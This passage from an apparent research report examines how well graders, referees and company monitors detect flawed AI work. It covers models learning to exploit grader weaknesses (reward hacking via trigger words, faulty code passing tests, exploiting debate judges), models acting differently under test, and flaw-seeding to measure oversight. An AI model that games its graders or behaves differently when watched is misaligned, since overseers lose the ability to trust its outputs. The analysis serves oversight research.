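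### How training selects the errors that a grader misses

The gap can also widen during training, even if the grader stays the same. Wrong answers that the grader rejects become rarer, while those it accepts can become more common.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers, 5% of obvious errors and 80% of near-misses. As a simplified form of training, the model learns after each round to reproduce the mix of answers that the grader accepted:

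| | Correct | Obvious errors | Near-misses | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| After one round | 71% | 8% | 21% | 60% |
| After two rounds | 79% | 0.5% | 21% | 78% |

The model has become much more accurate, and the grader accepts each kind of answer at the same rate as before. But most of the remaining errors are near-misses, so the false-acceptance rate has risen from 16% to 78%. If the grader accepted near-misses more readily than correct answers, further training would eventually replace the correct answers with near-misses.

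Gupta and Joshi found a similar distinction in the studies they surveyed. Random grading errors mostly slow learning because the model can't learn to cause them. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Errors the model can trigger are far more damaging. In another study, the grader always accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under normal grading.

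Those triggers are crude, and a person would notice them. An ordinary near-miss can exploit a grader's weakness less obviously. In the work by Wen and colleagues, for example, a trained model wrote faulty code that passed the tests people tried. Debate doesn't remove the problem either. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which models trained through debate learned to exploit the judge, and another in which debate training reduced exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback.

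Researchers still need to measure directly how false acceptances change during training. The fall in detection from 68% to 17% came from comparing two different models, and the stronger one may make subtler errors because it is more capable. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would save copies of a model throughout its training, collect wrong answers from each and have independent experts label them. They would then compare the false-acceptance rates of the grader used in training and a grader the model had never encountered. If only the training grader's rate rose, the model had probably learned that grader's weaknesses.

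### Gold labels beyond expert reach

All these designs need gold labels, and sandwiching fails once no expert can supply them. One alternative is to wait for events to reveal the answer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms taken between 2010 and 2013 and relied on two years of follow-up to classify the women as having cancer or being healthy. Labels like these can expose errors that every reader missed at the time.

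A Swedish trial that Sánchez describes used later outcomes to compare ways of reading scans. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening and counted the cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. The aneurysm study instead used labels from two senior specialists, and the more reliable imaging test was available for only one of the 20 scans.

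Later outcomes are imperfect labels for a particular judgement. A cancer found after 18 months may have been invisible on the original scan, in which case the reader made no avoidable mistake. The overseer's decision can also affect what anyone learns later, since a rejected engineering design is never built and nobody sees whether it would have failed. A label that arrives after two years describes the overseer's performance on models that are probably obsolete.

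Machine-checked proofs give much faster labels. A proof in Lean can establish a theorem that no available expert could verify by hand, but the formal statement may not match what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 possible faults in five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. The audit confirmed 398 of these faults by machine.

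A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that a separate proof in ordinary language is valid, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof. Failure to find a Lean proof doesn't show that a claim is false either. Researchers could make reliable near-misses by changing a condition in a verified lemma and having a computer prove the altered version false. Overseers would judge both versions in ordinary language, without the Lean code. Experts would still need to check that the wording matched the formal statements, but that is usually easier than checking the proofs.

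### Extrapolating the curve

A curve fitted to discrimination measured at several gaps may not predict discrimination at gaps too large to test. The flat sections in Engels and colleagues' model show one reason. If an overseer performs equally well against several models, the gap may not affect its skill, or the next model may be the first that is strong enough to mislead it. Researchers can't tell which is true from the results against the earlier models.

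The labels can also make the curve too optimistic. When experts disagree or can't solve a problem, researchers tend to leave it out, as happened with some of the medical questions in FindTheFlaws. The hardest part of the test then contains only problems experts could settle, and overseers may do worse on the ones left out.

A curve also needs a clearly defined horizontal axis. In Zhou and colleagues' study, harder problems mainly increased false rejections, while stronger generators mainly increased false acceptances. A curve fitted to a mixture of problem difficulty and generator strength would predict poorly if the next model differed mainly in one of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that trends in current models offer no formal guarantee about models that exceed human ability.

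Researchers can at least test such predictions while labels are still available. They could fit a curve using overseers slightly less able than the generator, use it to predict the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates of much weaker overseers on the same problems, and compare those predictions with the measured rates. If the predictions are wrong, the curve shouldn't be trusted on problems that experts can't label. Accurate predictions would support the curve only for less able overseers, so harder problems and stronger generators would each need a separate test.

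## Evidence from real review work

Real review work seldom yields a false-acceptance rate, because errors that nobody ever catches are missing from both the count of accepted errors and the total number of errors.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 shows why a review's error rate is hard to measure. OpenAI withdrew three of them, and another 14 needed repairs within four days, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). These 17 are about 2% of the total, but that isn't the error rate of OpenAI's internal review, because outside readers may have missed other flawed proofs. The 17 could be 85% of 20 flawed proofs or 10% of 170. Calculating the rate would also require knowing how many flawed proofs the review stopped before release.

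### First Proof's three rounds

First Proof is an unusually well-documented case of experts reviewing AI work. Its organisers collect problems that arose in mathematicians' own research and have no published solution, then ask AI systems for proofs. They have run three rounds of ten problems each.

In February 2026 the organisers posted the first ten problems online with encrypted answers, and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that announced the problems, warned that human experts would have to assess the proofs. There was no formal grading, only discussion on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI models together solved at least six of the ten, but the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped the models. OpenAI, for example, used human judgement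 to pick the best of a few attempts at some problems.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves with recruited referees. Four AI systems had 24 hours and no human help, and produced 39 solutions. Each problem's author suggested experts in the field, and the organisers confirmed three for each problem, or 30 in all. The referees, who each received modest research funding, met at Harvard for two days in June and read solutions labelled only with animal names. Two or three referees read each solution.

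Two days is fast for this kind of work. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

The referees used four grades:

- essentially flawless, with only stylistic disagreements;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
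- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair;
- reject, for a strategy that may not be salvageable.

Either of the top two grades counted as a pass. When referees weren't sure whether an error was minor or major, the organisers told them to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A proof could therefore pass with a real error in it, and some passing proofs would count as near-misses in a study that required every step to be right. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

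For its third round, in October, First Proof (2026) had 30 reviewers grade five systems at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026), and a proof needed an average of at least 0.5 to pass. Blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero. If a flawless proof earns 1 and a worthless one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

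ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models, produced passing proofs for nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so for seven. Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing for five problems and produced passing proofs for three of the other five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that negative scores account for the work of reading an incorrect proof. They may also change which incorrect proofs referees see, because if a system withholds proofs that fail its own checks, the remaining errors are probably subtler. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling results from the second and third rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

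### Where the referees differed

Some disagreements were more about standards than mathematics. On a problem in computability theory, one referee rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, although both thought it was correct. The first had noticed a misleading or even false description of the strategy, but nothing in the proof depended on it. Howlett attributes ProofCouncil's score of "six or seven" in the second round to borderline verdicts. In signal detection terms, these referees may have discriminated equally well but set different thresholds.

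One referee found a step unclear in a proof for a geometry problem, but further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Without that analysis, a referee might have recorded a gap in a correct proof.

Abouzaid and colleagues also describe faults that would be strange in a human manuscript. Several solutions to the geometry problem reused an earlier paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it. One solution to the computability problem proved statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove. Many solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments" to support a key claim. In a human proof, care with the routine steps is some evidence of care with the difficult ones. Referees who assume the same of AI proofs may accept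 too many of them.

First Proof can't show how often referees missed errors, because it treats their verdicts as correct. But the published reports allow a rough estimate. Suppose one referee finds 12 errors in a set of proofs and another finds 10, 6 of which are the same. The first referee found 60% of the second's errors, which suggests that the first referee's 12 are about 60% of the total, or 20 errors in all. Together the referees found 16, so they missed about 4. This calculation assumes that an error one referee misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Near-misses tend to fool both, so the true number of missed errors would be higher.

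The same limit affects anyone who uses the reports to test AI graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns them into a benchmark of 16 proofs, with 24 distinct errors in 13 of them. If a grader found an error that every referee had missed, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. Only three of the proofs are correct, so one false rejection would raise the false-rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

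The organisers could directly measure how well their referees tell correct proofs from flawed ones. They already have a human solution to each problem, which an expert checked in advance. They could rewrite these solutions in the style of the AI proofs, plant an error in some, and mix them in with the AI proofs. Ten problems a round would give only rough rates, but they would come from experts doing real refereeing.

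### A false premise that sounds like background knowledge

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures that problem authors described in the first round into four types:

- invented citations;
- important claims that a proof states as known facts, without support;
- a switch to an easier problem;
- steps that each work locally but don't fit together.

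Their main example of an unsupported claim comes from a problem about random fields, which assign a random value to every point in space. The problem is to determine whether adding a fixed smooth function to a field called Φ⁴₃ produces an equivalent probability distribution, meaning that the old and new distributions give zero probability to the same events.

Any finite run of coin tosses could come from a fair coin or from one that lands heads 51% of the time. In an infinite run, the share of heads settles at 50% for the fair coin and 51% for the other, which distinguishes the two distributions with certainty. Mathematicians call such distributions mutually singular, the opposite of equivalent.

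The AI model's argument went roughly like this:

1. The Φ⁴₃ distribution is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field.
2. Adding a smooth function to the Gaussian free field gives an equivalent distribution.
3. Adding the same function to two equivalent distributions keeps them equivalent.
4. The shifted Φ⁴₃ distribution is therefore equivalent to the original.

Steps 2 and 3 are true, and step 4 follows from the others. Step 1 is false in three dimensions, and the correct answer is that the distributions are mutually singular. The model introduced step 1 as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and gave no citation. A referee who checks only whether each line follows from the last will accept the proof. A referee will catch the error only if they know this field or routinely ask for a source when a proof relies on a supposedly standard fact.

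Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight new proofs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in First Proof. They found unsupported claims in all eight and no confirmed invented citations, so checking the references wouldn't have exposed the main faults. They also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks an AI model whether the claim needs support. It found a problem in four of the eight proofs (95% interval for the detection rate: 16% to 84%). Sound proofs use these phrases too, but all eight proofs were wrong, so the test can't show how often the tool would flag a sound one.

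### What people say about checking AI answers

Most people who review AI answers aren't referees. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States from 8 to 14 May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. In one question, the researchers asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI results, and 890 gave usable answers.

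| What people reported | Share of the 890 |
|---|---|
| Checking at least sometimes | 75% |
| Checking rarely or never | 24% |
| Comparing the result with other sources | 25% |
| Checking when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 11% |

The 75% is a share of the 669 people who answered the question, not of the public. They made up 45% of the full sample, which also included many people who didn't use generative AI. The question was open-ended, so probably more of them use other sources than the 25% who mentioned doing so.

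Self-report helps researchers learn why people check or don't, which would be hard to learn from a record of clicks. Some respondents checked only work that mattered or that others would see. Some said checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and others checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results.

Self-reports can't show whether people check AI answers as often as they say. People may exaggerate a habit that sounds responsible, and "I always check" may mean opening the cited source or rereading the answer for a few seconds. Without gold labels for the answers people saw, their reports also can't show whether their checks distinguish correct answers from near-misses.

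Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only results that look suspicious may skip the check when errors are hard to spot. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of obvious errors suspicious but only 10% of near-misses, and checking exposes an error 90% of the time. The reviewer would catch 72% of obvious errors and 9% of near-misses. They could still truthfully say that they check AI answers and usually find the mistake when they do.

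The survey is also more than a year old, and both AI use and AI errors have changed since then. A better study would give people answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, record what they do with them, and compare that with what they say they do.

### A proposal to seed flaws in companies' own work

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies measure their own review by placing flaws in the work of the AI agents they use internally and reporting the share that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. The researchers want a US government centre to develop the reporting standard and independent assessors to examine the results. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that already runs tests of this kind on companies' automated monitors.

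Laboratory studies with planted errors test an overseer in isolation. Seeding errors into real work would test the whole review process, including how much work the monitors cover and which cases reach a person. At Anthropic, monitors on the main internal platform flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at any company.

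The proposal needs a clearer rule for what counts as catching a flaw. Suppose a company seeds 100 flaws and its monitors flag 80. People review 40 of the flagged flaws and recognise 30, and they also find two of the 20 that the monitors missed. The process missed 18 flaws if a flag alone counts as a catch, but 68 if a person has to recognise the flaw. The proposal describes the measure as the share of flaws that bypass both monitors and people, which suggests the first count. But it also says the measure should account for failures of human review, which requires the second. Companies could avoid the ambiguity by reporting the result at each stage.

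Interpreting a miss rate also requires a false-alarm rate, which companies can estimate from ordinary work. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two records in every thousand. If nearly all the agents' work is sound, the monitors' false-alarm rate is at most about 0.2%. If they also flagged 80% of seeded flaws, their d′ on those flaws would be about 3.8. For human reviewers, companies would have to report how often the reviewers judge sound work to be flawed.

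Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Companies would report how often people override flawed proposals from AI agents. Here too, the figure means little unless the company also reports how often the same people override sound proposals.

They cite two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often officers spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator's testing programme has but the laboratory does not, or face sanctions. AI companies would be at a disadvantage by comparison, because a serious flaw in a research project is much harder to define than a weapon or a blood value.

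### How many seeded flaws a test needs

If reviewers miss a share p of all seeded flaws, the chance that they catch every one of n independent flaws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on the miss rate when reviewers have missed none:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n. With 60 seeded flaws and none missed, the bound is 4.9%. Tighter bounds take many more flaws:

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Flaws needed if reviewers miss none | Flaws needed if they miss one |
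|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A company that seeds 60 flaws should expect its reviewers to miss some, even if they are good. If their true miss rate is 2%, the chance that they catch all 60 is 30%. If they miss three, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 12%.

First Proof could reveal little about its referees. Even if all 39 solutions in the second round had been flawed and the referees had rejected every one, the same formula would have given an upper bound of 7.4% on their false-acceptance rate.

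The flaws also have to be reasonably independent. Sixty variations on a few ideas provide much less evidence than 60 different flaws, because a reviewer who recognises one variation will probably recognise the rest. If the 60 variations provided only as much evidence as 20 independent flaws, a perfect result would give a bound of 14%.

### Objections to seeding

Reviewers may behave differently when they know about the tests. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes seeded tests overstate detection in ordinary work, and that AI models also act differently when they suspect a test. Short, announced tests are the most likely to overstate detection. If seeding is permanent and reviewers never know which items are tests, the extra care becomes part of ordinary work, so the measured detection rate is closer to the real one.

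Seeding also makes flaws more common. In the fake-ID experiment described earlier, people became more lenient when mismatches were rare, so reviewers who see many seeded flaws may be stricter than usual. This limits how quickly a company can test its human reviewers. If people review 50 records a week and the company adds six seeded ones each week, it would take ten weeks to reach 60 seeded records, and even at that rate more than a tenth of the records they read would be seeded.

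Another objection is that seeded flaws may not resemble real ones. A company that chooses its own flaws has an incentive to choose easy ones. Independent assessors could write the flaws instead and report the results by type. They could also include reconstructions of real flaws that the company discovered late, though the test would still omit flaws nobody has discovered. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because catching all of 3,000 easy flaws gives a precise miss rate only for easy flaws.

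The rarity of real flaws creates a separate difficulty, because a miss rate alone doesn't show how many get through. If reviewers miss seeded and real flaws equally often, we can estimate the total number of real flaws by dividing the number they catch by the share of seeded flaws they catch. For example, if they catch 20 real flaws in a year, a 5% miss rate implies that there were about 21 and one got through, while a 60% miss rate implies that there were about 50 and 30 got through.

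When reviewers catch no real flaws, the estimated number of real flaws is zero whatever the miss rate, but a higher miss rate makes that estimate less certain. With a miss rate of 60%, the chance of missing all of five real flaws is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so a year without a catch is still compatible with five serious flaws. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of missing both of two real flaws is 0.25%.
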